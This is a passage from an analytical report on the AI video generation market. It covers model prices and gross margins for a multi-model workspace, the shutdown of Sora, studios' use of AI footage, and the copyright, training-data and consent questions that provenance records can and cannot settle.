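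Fast turnover helps both fal's business and Sequoia's argument about Preview, but Chinese producers describe a similar habit. In 钛媒体's *价格从“元”降到“分”，AI视频的下半场开打了*, someone in the AI short-drama business says that producers grade their scripts and use the stronger models only for the best ones.

Changing models halfway through a job is harder than changing between jobs. Seedance 2.5 accepts up to 50 references, while MAGI-2 accepts 20 (ten images, five videos and five sound files). If the agency had prepared 30 references for Seedance, it would have to drop at least ten of them to use MAGI-2. A workspace can reduce this work by keeping the references in order, but the bakery might still look slightly different in the new shots because a different model generated them.

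A reseller like fal is both a help and a threat to Preview. One connection to fal could replace separate deals with dozens of model makers, but any rival can make the same connection. Model makers sometimes give fal exclusive access to a new model, occasionally permanently, so a workspace that avoids resellers could miss some new models. Fal also has a visual tool that marketing teams use to link models together without writing code. A few more features would turn it into a simple workspace.

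### The closure of Sora

A leading video model can disappear suddenly, as Sora did. OpenAI released Sora 2 with a social video app on 30 September 2025. In March 2026 it announced it would discontinue both the app and the API. According to a notice on OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025), the product was no longer available from 26 April. Artificial Analysis still listed an API price in about June, so outside software may have kept access for longer, or the list may have been out of date.

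The model was still competitive in May, when OpenAI ranked fourth on Arena, four points behind Google. The problem was the cost of running the service. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* reports an estimate of $1 million a day, while daily users fell from about 1 million at launch to under 500,000. At 500,000 users, that is $2 per person per day, or about $60 a month, far more than most people would pay for an entertainment app.

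A much higher figure, $15 million a day, appeared in a March headline in the Chinese newspaper 每日经济新闻, linked from 可's *AI视频生成公司Sand.ai三个月连续完成两轮融资* (2026). That would be about $5.5 billion a year. One estimate may cover the busiest weeks and the other a quieter period, but neither comes from published accounts, so the true cost could be higher or lower than both.

OpenAI moved the computing power to coding and business products. *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora* (杨, 2026) reports that the company also ended a planned deal with Disney worth about $1 billion. According to the 每日经济新闻 headline, Sora's own staff didn't know about the closure and had met with Disney the evening before. A workspace with 100 studios has no reason to expect warning of a closure if Disney got none.

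Sora's closure is a good argument for using a workspace with several models. An agency that had built its whole process around Sora would have had to start again, while one that used Sora in Preview could have kept its shot list, references and approvals and generated the remaining shots with another model.

Sora may return as a competitor to Preview. In October, The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported that OpenAI was discussing the model's future with a startup that makes AI video for film-makers. The startup's founders are Jeffrey Katzenberg, the former head of DreamWorks; Bill Peebles, who led the research on Sora; and Sujay Jaswa, a former finance chief of Dropbox. According to 深眸财经's *AI视频生成没有「终局」* (2026) and 智东西's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026), the startup would adapt Sora and sell software or services based on it, and OpenAI would receive shares. OpenAI and the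 startup had not yet agreed whether the startup would get the model's weights, which it would need to run Sora independently.

### What a second of video costs

The table gives the makers' published prices for every model except Seedance 2.0, with Chinese prices converted at 6.75 yuan to the dollar. The June prices come from Artificial Analysis, the October ones from 钛媒体 and the November one from 量子位. For Seedance 2.0, the table uses the price that *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* reports for outside providers such as Higgsfield, and ByteDance's own price may differ. All prices are for 1080p video except the Seedance 2.0 price, which is for 720p.

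| Model | Maker | Date in 2026 | Price per second | 240 takes for the flask commercial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 | Google | About June | $0.40 | $480 |
| Seedance 2.0 | ByteDance | Spring | $0.30 | $360 |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | Kuaishou | About June | $0.28 | $336 |
| Kling, Chinese price | Kuaishou | October | $0.18 | $213 |
| Vidu Q4 Preview | Shengshu | October | $0.11 | $133 |
| Veo 3.1 Lite | Google | About June | $0.08 | $96 |
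| MAGI-2 | Sand.ai | November | $0.07 | $89 |
| Grok Imagine | xAI | About June | $0.07 | $84 |
| LTX-2.3 Fast | Lightricks | About June | $0.04 | $48 |

Cheaper models have improved most. MAGI-2 costs about a tenth as much as closed models of similar quality, according to 量子位. In October, Vidu's makers advertised an introductory price of just over one cent per second. That offer exaggerates how far prices have fallen, because Vidu's ordinary API price at 720p was only slightly lower than the previous version's. The two Kling prices don't prove a cut either, since Chinese customers may pay less than foreign ones.

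ByteDance, by contrast, charges 70 yuan per million tokens for Seedance 2.5, 52% more than the 46 yuan it charges for Seedance 2.0. It evidently expects customers to pay extra for longer clips and more references. But Arena's voters ranked the new version one place below the old one in November, and Kling 4.0 and MAGI-2 can now also generate 30 seconds in one go. If customers don't see much difference, ByteDance will have trouble keeping the higher price.

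The price per second also leaves out failed takes. 钛媒体 cites a brokerage's estimate that up to 90% of Seedance 2.0's takes are usable, compared with an earlier industry average of about 20%. Dividing the price by the usable share gives the cost of a usable second:

Seedance 2.0: $0.30 ÷ 0.90 = $0.33

a 7-cent model with the old success rate: $0.07 ÷ 0.20 = $0.35

On these figures, the model that costs four times as much is slightly cheaper to use, and the artist has far fewer bad takes to watch. The 90% is a best case, and a director may reject a usable take for artistic reasons. But an agency that chose models by price alone could easily spend more.

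Some videos may not need a video model at all. General AI models can now write code that draws an animation, then add a voice and music. 深眸财经 describes a promotional video for a startup that cost only $2 to make with Claude Opus 5.5. The user can change a colour or a caption by editing a few lines of code, without generating the clip again. This method suits charts, product demonstrations and moving text. It won't produce convincing footage of a person, such as a baker, but it could take some of the simpler advertising work that large forecasts for AI video depend on.

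### What the model makers earn

Kling's annualised revenue had reached $500 million by May, according to another 每日经济新闻 headline. Its owner, the Chinese video company Kuaishou, has been separating it into an independent business. 深眸财经 reports that Kling's first funding round of its own raised nearly $3 billion at a post-money valuation of more than $18 billion, and that Kling has to list on a stock exchange before 2031. The valuation is about 36 times the May revenue, compared with 23 times for Cursor and 11 for Higgsfield, although Kling's revenue has probably grown since May. Searches found no profit figure for Kling, so the valuation reflects investors' expectations rather than known profits.

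More is public about Sand.ai, because one of its investors is a listed company. In 2025, Sand.ai had revenue of 366,000 yuan (about $54,000) and a net loss of 187 million yuan ($28 million), according to *Sand.ai完成2亿美元融资* (乐天, 2026). In the first half of 2026, revenue rose to 17.4 million yuan ($2.6 million) and the loss was 152 million yuan ($23 million), almost nine times revenue.

Those results are from before the launch of MAGI-2, which could sell much better than Sand.ai's earlier products. But even if generating video cost nothing, the company would have to sell another 304 million seconds of it, about 84,000 hours, every six months at half a yuan per second to cover a loss of that size.

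Investors have been willing to fund these losses. Sand.ai was reported in June to have raised more than $100 million in two rounds within three months. The company raised another $200 million in November, which brought its total for the year to $300 million and valued it at about $1 billion.

PixVerse, another Chinese video company, had annualised revenue of $40 million at the end of 2025, according to *AI短视频正在吃掉更多Token* (宋, 2026). Its co-founder 谢旭璋 said the company prices its API around the middle of the market and avoids a price war. He doesn't expect a single winner in AI video, because film, long-form video and short video each produced several successful companies. The rankings so far support his view, though he has an obvious interest in saying so.

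Much of what customers spend on generation therefore goes to the owners of chips and data centres, and investors in companies like Sand.ai add to it. fal's founders said that large cloud companies can charge two or three times as much as newer, smaller ones, so some of those owners probably do well. The investors' money in effect subsidises workspaces, because it lets suppliers sell video for less than they spend developing and running the models. If investors lose patience, weaker model makers will raise prices or close, as Sora did, and the survivors will have less competition.

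### A workspace's gross margin

A workspace can charge for seats, generation or both. Preview's founders know the combined approach from Veed. According to Sacra's *Veed's subscription plus metered AI*, the extra generation should bring in high-margin revenue, though that depends on the markup.

Suppose an agency has ten seats at $100 a month and makes one flask commercial a month. As in the earlier illustration, the workspace buys the 240 takes for $360 and sells them for $400, keeping a tenth. Storage and support for the ten seats cost it another $100. Its gross margin is then

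($1,400 − $460) ÷ $1,400 = 67%

The next table shows what happens if the agency generates ten times as much, or if the supplier halves its price. After a price cut, the workspace can lower its own price and still keep a tenth, or charge the same as before.

| Monthly use and supplier's price | Revenue | Direct costs | Gross profit | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 takes, full price | $1,400 | $460 | $940 | 67% |
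| 240 takes, half price, customer gets the saving | $1,200 | $280 | $920 | 77% |
| 240 takes, half price, workspace keeps the saving | $1,400 | $280 | $1,120 | 80% |
| 2,400 takes, full price | $5,000 | $3,700 | $1,300 | 26% |
| 2,400 takes, half price, customer gets the saving | $3,000 | $1,900 | $1,100 | 37% |
| 2,400 takes, half price, workspace keeps the saving | $5,000 | $1,900 | $3,100 | 62% |

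Ten times as much generation raises gross profit by only 38%, from $940 to $1,300, and cuts the margin from 67% to 26%. This is a serious problem for Sequoia's argument that a workspace will benefit from the billions of dollars of inference running through it. Such heavy use is realistic. One of fal's founders described projects in which changing a single element and regenerating everything costs $1,000, and said he had seen individuals spend half a million dollars.

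A workspace gains much more from a cheaper supplier if it keeps the saving. In the heavy-use case, its gross profit more than doubles, from $1,300 to $3,100. If it lowers its price instead, the margin improves but the gross profit falls to $1,100, because a tenth of a smaller bill is less money. The agency would have to generate twice as many takes to make up the difference. Competition will probably force most workspaces to lower their prices, since customers can look up what the model makers charge and some rivals, such as Genvid, let customers pay a supplier directly.

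If the agency paid the supplier directly, the workspace would earn $1,000 from the seats, spend $100 and keep $900, a margin of 90%. That is only $40 less than in the first row of the table, so the workspace could stop reselling generation to a customer with modest needs without much harm.

The worst choice would be unlimited generation for a flat fee. If the agency paid $1,400 a month, the workspace would lose $2,300 a month on 2,400 takes at the supplier's full price. It would still lose $500 a month if the supplier halved that price.

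Preview's prices, gross margin and method of charging for generation are not public. It could be earning a healthy margin on seats, adding a small markup to other companies' models, or using some of its $12 million to subsidize generation for the studios it wants as customers.

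## Will studios release AI footage, and does a record of its making help?

Preview depends on customers releasing the footage they generate, however it charges them. Sequoia Capital argues that the "biggest roadblock" to the film industry's use of AI is scattered tools and finished takes that nobody can trace for rights clearance. If so, software that keeps good records could help get much more AI footage released. But Preview can do less about poor images, unsettled law or opposition from artists, if those are the bigger obstacles.

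Sequoia is right that weak records of how AI footage was made are a problem, but it probably ranks the problem too high. Netflix has used generative AI in hundreds of titles this year, so weak records haven't kept studios away from it. A provenance record can show which people, source images and model produced a shot, but not whether the model's maker trained it lawfully or whether the shot copies someone else's work.

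### AI footage in released films and series

In July, Netflix told shareholders that roughly 300 of its titles had used generative AI in 2026, mostly in post-production. Engadget's *Netflix says it's already used AI in 'roughly 300' titles this year* (2026) names three with especially complex AI sequences: *Glory* from India, *Brasil 70: A Saga do Tri* from Brazil and *The American Experiment* from the United States. *Netflix used AI to produce 17 minutes of a documentary* (Gerut, 2026) reports that crews used AI to enhance crowd scenes, opening shots and historical battles.

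The figure of 300 shows that use is widespread, but not how much footage is involved, because a title in which AI repaired one background counts the same as one with a generated battle. The five-episode documentary *The American Experiment* gives a better idea of scale. It contains 17 minutes of AI-enhanced footage, about 7% of the series if each episode lasts 50 minutes. Netflix's co-chief executive Ted Sarandos said this footage took half the usual time and money. He presumably compared the cost with an estimate for conventional visual effects, which outsiders can't check.

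*The Eternaut*, in 2025, was Netflix's first original production with AI-generated footage in the final version, according to Dataconomy's *Netflix sets rules on AI use in film and TV production* (2025). AI tools replaced a visual effects company on that job, and Sarandos said they worked ten times faster. The 300 titles a year later aren't directly comparable, since some may have used AI only for material that never reached the screen.

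Netflix may spend up to $20 billion on films and series this year, and Sarandos expects to put most savings from AI into making more of them. That would be good for companies that sell production software, but Netflix is also buying its own. In March it acquired InterPositive, Ben Affleck's film technology company, reportedly for up to $600 million, fifty times what Preview has raised. The largest studios may therefore want less from an outside workspace than Sequoia hopes.

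Searches found no similar count from another big studio, and no 2026 survey that asked studios or agencies what holds them back. A lawsuit may produce some of the missing evidence. Disney and other studios are suing the image generator Midjourney, which asked for information about their own use of AI. In June, the court ordered the studios to hand over documents showing when they had approved consumer-facing AI images or video featuring the works in dispute (Tushnet, 2026, *Midjourney can’t force Disney to disclose the prompts it used*). Those documents go to Midjourney's lawyers and may never become public.

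### "Hell Grind" and the limits of an all-AI feature

Netflix mostly adds AI footage to filmed productions. Preview's rival Higgsfield went much further with *Hell Grind*, a 95-minute action fantasy that it showed privately to the industry at Cannes in May. Screen Daily reports that the film cost under $500,000, mostly for computing, and that the team made it in about two weeks from a script developed over several years. Higgsfield's chief executive, Alex Mashrabov, estimated that a comparable traditional film could cost around $50 million.

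This hundredfold saving is much less believable than Netflix's claim of half the cost, because Mashrabov sells the platform and the comparison assumes that audiences would accept *Hell Grind* in place of a $50 million film. Screen Daily's report was written before the public premiere and names no distributor, so it can't show whether people would pay to see the film.

The production figures are more useful. The first 25 minutes took 16,181 generations for 253 shots, or about 64 takes per shot. That is over three times the 20 assumed for the flask commercial. At the same rate, the whole film would need about 61,500 takes, roughly twice the number in the earlier feature-film example and far too many to log by hand in two weeks.

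The film also suggests that the earlier dollar examples were too low. If the budget was close to $500,000 and more than half of it paid for computing, each take cost at least $4, compared with $1.50 for five seconds of Seedance 2.0. The team may have generated longer clips, and also had to pay for any still images. Either way, all-AI films could lead to more inference spending than their running time suggests, which slightly supports Sequoia's forecast.

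But a record of how those takes were made would not have improved them. Mashrabov compared difficult scenes to playing a slot machine, because shots with several characters sometimes needed hundreds of attempts before everyone stood and moved in the right place. The Hollywood director Chuck Russell praised the characters in *Hell Grind*, though his company is a partner of Higgsfield. Russell plans to combine live actors with generated settings, the kind of hybrid production that Preview hopes to serve. This approach avoids much of what video models do worst.

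### Who owns a generated shot

A studio normally wants to own its footage so that it can stop others from copying it. This is difficult under American law when a model generated the shot, because copyright requires a human author. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) covers how that rule applies to AI. The office concluded that copyright doesn't cover purely AI-generated material, according to the New York State Bar Association's *Assessing Human Authorship in AI-Generated Works*.

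The courts support the basic rule that a copyrighted work needs a human author. The federal appeals court in Washington held that this applies from the start of a work, in a case about an AI-generated picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. JD Supra's *Supreme Court Denies Review in AI Authorship Case* explains that neither the courts nor the Copyright Office has clearly defined how much a person has to contribute.

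The artist Jason Allen is testing this in a Colorado court. Allen wrote more than 600 prompts to produce an image with Midjourney, won a prize at the Colorado State Fair with it, and sued when the U.S. Copyright Office refused to register the copyright. In January, the office told the court that prompting and choosing among the results did not make Allen the author, however much effort he put in (U.S. Copyright Office's *US reply brief and cross motion for summary judgment* (2026)). The law firm McBrayer expected a ruling by the end of September, but searches found none.

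The office's argument weakens the agency's claim to own take 14 of shot 7 in the flask commercial. The record contains the prompt and shows that the director chose this take over 19 others, but the office doesn't count either as authorship. A full log of all 240 takes would prove that the agency worked hard, but not that it owns the footage. If Allen wins, the same log could become valuable evidence of authorship.

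The record is already useful for separating human work from the model's work. The Copyright Office expects applicants to claim only their own original contributions, according to The Fashion Law's *Copyright Office Doubles Down on AI Authorship Stance in the Midjourney Case* (2026). The agency could claim the script, any photographs its staff took, and probably the editor's arrangement of the 12 shots. The storyboard picture for shot 7 was also generated, so it adds little to that claim. If an artist had drawn it by hand, the agency would at least own the drawing, and the record would show that it came before the video.

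Creators can register such mixed works. In November, Copyright Alliance's *Creator Spotlight with Creative Technologist Kent Keirsey* (2026) described Keirsey's experience of registering work he makes with generative AI.

Ownership matters more for some productions than others. A coffee company may not care whether a competitor could legally copy 2.5 seconds of Mila kneading dough, since the campaign will end within weeks and the company's trademark still protects its name. A studio that wants to sell sequels and toys based on a generated character has far more to lose, so film studios have a reason to keep human designers and actors central to a production, whichever software they use.

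### Whether the model's maker trained it lawfully

Video models learn from huge collections of existing images and video, much of it copyrighted. American AI companies mostly rely on fair use, a rule that allows some copying without the owner's permission. Judges consider, among other things, whether the copying serves a new purpose and whether it harms the market for the original. As of 5 November, US courts had not settled whether training qualifies as fair use, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026).

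The early rulings on generative AI slightly favour the model makers. Contreras (2026), in *AI Copyright*, summarises two of them. In a case against Anthropic, the judge accepted training a language model as fair use, but not building a library of pirated books. Meta also won on fair use, although that judge thought training would usually be unlawful and blamed the lawyers for the writers suing Meta for arguing weakly. The law firm Morrison Foerster saw judges beginning to agree that training a general-purpose model is highly transformative, meaning it uses the copied material for a very different purpose (*AI trends for 2026 copyright litigation*, 2026).

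Two developments this autumn were less encouraging for model makers. On 29 September, an appeals court in Philadelphia rejected the fair use defence of Ross Intelligence, which had trained a legal search engine on summaries owned by Thomson Reuters. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) calls the decision the first of its kind by an American appeals court. A month later, a judge hearing music publishers' claims against Anthropic called the company's fair use arguments "slippery", according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

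The Ross ruling may not help film studios much. The appeals court stressed that the case did not involve generative AI, though lawyers expect to test its reasoning in other AI cases almost immediately (Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*). The lower court had ruled against Ross because Ross copied the summaries to build a competing product. Studios can make a similar argument about a model that learned from films and generates footage for other films. Model makers will reply that their models produce something new, whereas Ross's search engine only pointed to existing court opinions.

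The record of take 14 identifies the model as "Video model A, version 2.1", so a producer knows whom to ask about the training data but not what the data contained. The studios had to sue Midjourney to find out what its data contained, and an ordinary customer of a workspace can't demand the same disclosure. An order of 29 September requires Midjourney to locate all the pictures and video used for five generations of its image model and for its video model, and to copy everything to storage controlled by the studios' lawyers. A named person has to swear that nothing is missing (PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026)).

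Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026) says companies that use other people's datasets should be able to show where the data came from and how they checked it. Only the model maker can supply this evidence. Producers can ask the model maker for a written promise to pay if they are sued, which would be worth more than any log of prompts. It is unknown whether Preview obtains such promises from its suppliers or passes them on to studios.

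Recording which model made each shot helps if a problem arises later. In July, a car photography company sued Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt for allegedly training image generators on at least 100,000 of its pictures (Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says*). Suppose such a case led a distributor to ask a studio to replace every shot from one supplier. If a film had 1,500 generated shots, 400 of them from that supplier, the studio could use the record to identify those 400 in minutes. Without it, a cautious studio might have to replace all 1,500. At 20 five-second takes per shot, replacing the other 1,100 would mean watching about 31 more hours of footage.

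### Whether the footage copies a protected work

A lawfully trained model can still generate a picture of Darth Vader. This is the easier part of the studios' lawsuits to understand, because a judge or jury can compare the generated picture with the original. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery are suing the Chinese company MiniMax, whose video generator won an industry test in October, over characters including Darth Vader, Wonder Woman and the Minions. They also object to MiniMax's advertising for featuring their characters and calling the product a Hollywood studio in your pocket, according to Kastner, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *AI Back in Court*.

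On 22 May, the judge refused MiniMax's request to dismiss the case, writing that the studios had plausibly alleged "widespread, intentional acts of direct and secondary infringement" (MLex's *Minimax fails to beat US copyright infringement claims by movie studios* (2026)). Direct infringement means making the copies, and secondary infringement means encouraging or helping users to make them. The ruling doesn't establish that MiniMax did either. The two sides must now exchange evidence, which could take many months.

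Midjourney is trying to remove the secondary claim from its case. It relies on a Supreme Court ruling from March that limited internet providers' liability for what their customers copy. The studios argue that the ruling still lets them sue a company that deliberately promotes infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. The motion was still pending in mid-October. The outcome could matter to Preview, which also gives users access to models that may copy famous characters. A workspace that never advertises such uses should be much safer than one that does.

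The record of take 14 would help if a film company complained that Mila looked like one of its characters. The agency could show that her face came from photographs of an actor and that the prompt mentioned no character or film. But the generated bakery might have a poster on its wall that closely resembles a cartoon mouse, because the model was trained on similar posters. That poster could still be unlawful even though the prompt didn't ask for it, so somebody has to check the finished picture even with the record.

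Automatic checks can find some of these problems. But Higgsfield's resemblance check has a reported accuracy of 86.6%, so it would be wrong about roughly 200 shots in a 1,500-shot film, with both false alarms and missed copies. A lawyer would still have to review anything important.

Records can also protect a studio that generates a bad take but never releases it. Users often alter generated material before releasing it, so the intellectual property lawyer Randall McCarthy argues that an output may not be the finished work (Bloomberg Government's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation*). If take 9 contained the mouse poster and take 14 did not, a version history would show which one the agency used.

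The same log could also help the other side, because if an artist had typed a famous character's name into a prompt, the character's owner could find it there. The studios suing Midjourney could keep their unused test prompts secret because their lawyers had created them to prepare the case. A production's everyday log wouldn't normally qualify for that protection. Deleting the log might not help, because the model maker may keep its own copy. Tushnet notes that Midjourney is still free to search its own systems for what the studios typed.

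### Whether performers agreed

Among legal questions, a provenance record helps most with consent. The record for take 14 links Mila's face to photographs of an actor who signed a form. If the actor agreed to one campaign for one year, then when the year ends, the agency can find all seven shots and 140 takes that use the photographs. Without the links, the agency could easily reuse old pictures of Mila in the next commercial by mistake.

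The signed form has to cover this particular use. Permission to photograph an actor may not include permission to generate a new performance, and the actor's union contract may set further conditions. The entry would be more useful if it listed the permitted uses and an expiry date, so the software could warn an artist before generating a take. Sequoia doesn't say whether Preview can do this.

The record also does not help when a model produces a real person's likeness by accident. A model asked for "a customer" in shot 11 may generate someone who looks like a well-known actor. The actor could still object, even though the log would correctly show that the agency used no photographs of them.

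Mishandling performers' consent can hurt a Hollywood studio even if nobody sues, because the studio needs the same performers for its next films. Gerut notes that protection from AI was a central issue in the 2023 strikes against Netflix and other studios.

### What Netflix asks producers to document

Producers who sell to a streaming service also have to meet its rules. Netflix published guidance on generative AI in 2025 and expects partners to tell it about any intended use. Low-risk uses generally don't need a legal review, but final footage and performers' likenesses get more scrutiny, according to TV Technology's *Netflix Lays Out Guidance for Using Generative AI in Content Production*. Cineuropa gives mood boards, reference images and temporary mock-ups as examples of low-risk material. Producers have to ask for written approval for anything beyond that.

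Willison (2025) and IBC reproduce the guidance's five main conditions. If the flask commercial were a scene in a Netflix series, the record for take 14 would help with each condition to a different degree.

| Netflix's condition | What the record shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The output doesn't recreate material that the production doesn't own | The sources of the reference images | Whether the picture resembles something else |
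| The tool doesn't store, reuse or train on the production's data | Which model received the images | What the model maker did with them |
| The tool runs in a secure business environment where possible | Which tool the artist used | How secure it is |
| Generated material is temporary and stays out of the final version | That the director approved the take for use | Whether Netflix agreed to an exception |
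| Performers consent to generated performances, and so do people whose union-covered work AI replaces | The actor's consent form | Whether the form covers this use |

The condition about data is awkward for a workspace like Preview because it sends reference images to outside models, and each model maker has its own terms. If one supplier keeps the photographs, the whole production could be in breach. A workspace could let a producer block every model that Netflix hasn't accepted, which would prevent the mistake instead of only recording it. Sequoia doesn't mention such a control.

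The rule about temporary material is less strict in practice than it looks. *The American Experiment* has 17 minutes of AI-enhanced footage, so Netflix is evidently willing to approve exceptions. Fejes says hybrid films are coming to streaming platforms this year, and any for Netflix would need similar permission.

Mark Lezama, a copyright lawyer at Knobbe Martens, told a trade publication that the guidance can reduce Netflix's legal risk, but that its success depends on whether partners comply. This is a good commercial argument for automatic records, because Netflix can't watch every artist at every supplier, and a log made during the work is harder to fake than a form filled in at the end. Still, none of the five conditions mentions keeping a log, so a careful producer could probably meet them without recording all 240 takes.

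Insurers might also want such evidence before covering a film against copyright claims. Searches found no insurer's published requirements for AI footage, so it's unclear whether a workspace's record would lower the price of a policy.

### Records, signed credentials and labels

Content Credentials, a standard from the industry group C2PA, attach signed data to a file. Anyone who receives the file can check who signed the data and whether someone has changed it since. Preview's record, as far as Sequoia describes it, belongs to the project rather than to the file, so it can include rejected takes, consent forms and private comments that an agency wouldn't send out with a commercial.

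Preview could combine the two by keeping the full history and attaching a short signed summary to take 14 when it goes to the editor. Without something attached, the clip can easily lose its link to the record. The digital fingerprint in the illustrative record identifies one exact file, so it no longer matches once the editor cuts the clip to 2.5 seconds and saves it again. Signed data can also be lost if the editing program leaves it out of the new file.

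A signature also doesn't make the information true. If Jovana uploaded a picture from the internet and labelled it as the client's photograph, a signed summary would still contain the wrong label. Sequoia doesn't mention Content Credentials, so it is unknown whether Preview supports them.

Labelling requires much less information. A producer first has to know which footage a model generated to comply with the European Union's duty to label AI content. That is obvious in an all-AI commercial, but in a hybrid series with hundreds of altered shots, a record that survives editing could save days of checking. The producer would still need a lawyer to decide which shots require a label.

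### Is poor traceability really the biggest obstacle?

Sequoia's claim combines several problems that together surely slow down professional teams: separate applications, too much material and missing records. But a team has to reach an acceptable take before anyone can clear it, and *Hell Grind* shows how hard that still is for complicated scenes. For films made entirely with AI, image quality is probably the bigger obstacle. Preview can make it easier to find the best of 64 takes, but it relies on the model makers to reduce the number of takes needed.

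Some film-makers reject generative AI itself. Guillermo del Toro, who directed *Frankenstein* for Netflix, said in 2025 that he would "rather die" than use it. Better records won't persuade a director who feels that way. They might reassure an actor whose main worry is unauthorised copying, but not a visual effects artist who expects to lose work. That fear is reasonable, because AI replaced a visual effects company's work on *The Eternaut*.

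AI has a cost advantage for now. Netflix reports savings of half, and even if *Hell Grind* cost several times what Higgsfield says, it would be cheap for an action film. Audience reaction is much less certain. *Hell Grind* could have been a useful test, but searches found no reliable audience or box-office figures. Netflix's 300 titles don't settle the question either, since viewers may not notice a generated crowd in the background and could react differently to a generated lead actor.

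Traceability probably matters most for shots that already look good enough, in productions with a lot to lose. A small agency may release a commercial after a quick look by the client, while a studio's lawyers may reject an equally good shot because nobody can explain where a face came from. Preview's customers reportedly include agencies for Fortune 500 brands and Hollywood film-makers, so some of them should have this problem. This market is narrower than the whole film industry, but its customers can afford a solution.

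Sequoia's ranking would be more convincing if a studio or streaming service said it had turned down good AI footage because the records were missing, or if a distributor or insurer offered better terms to productions that keep such records. Searches found no public example of either.
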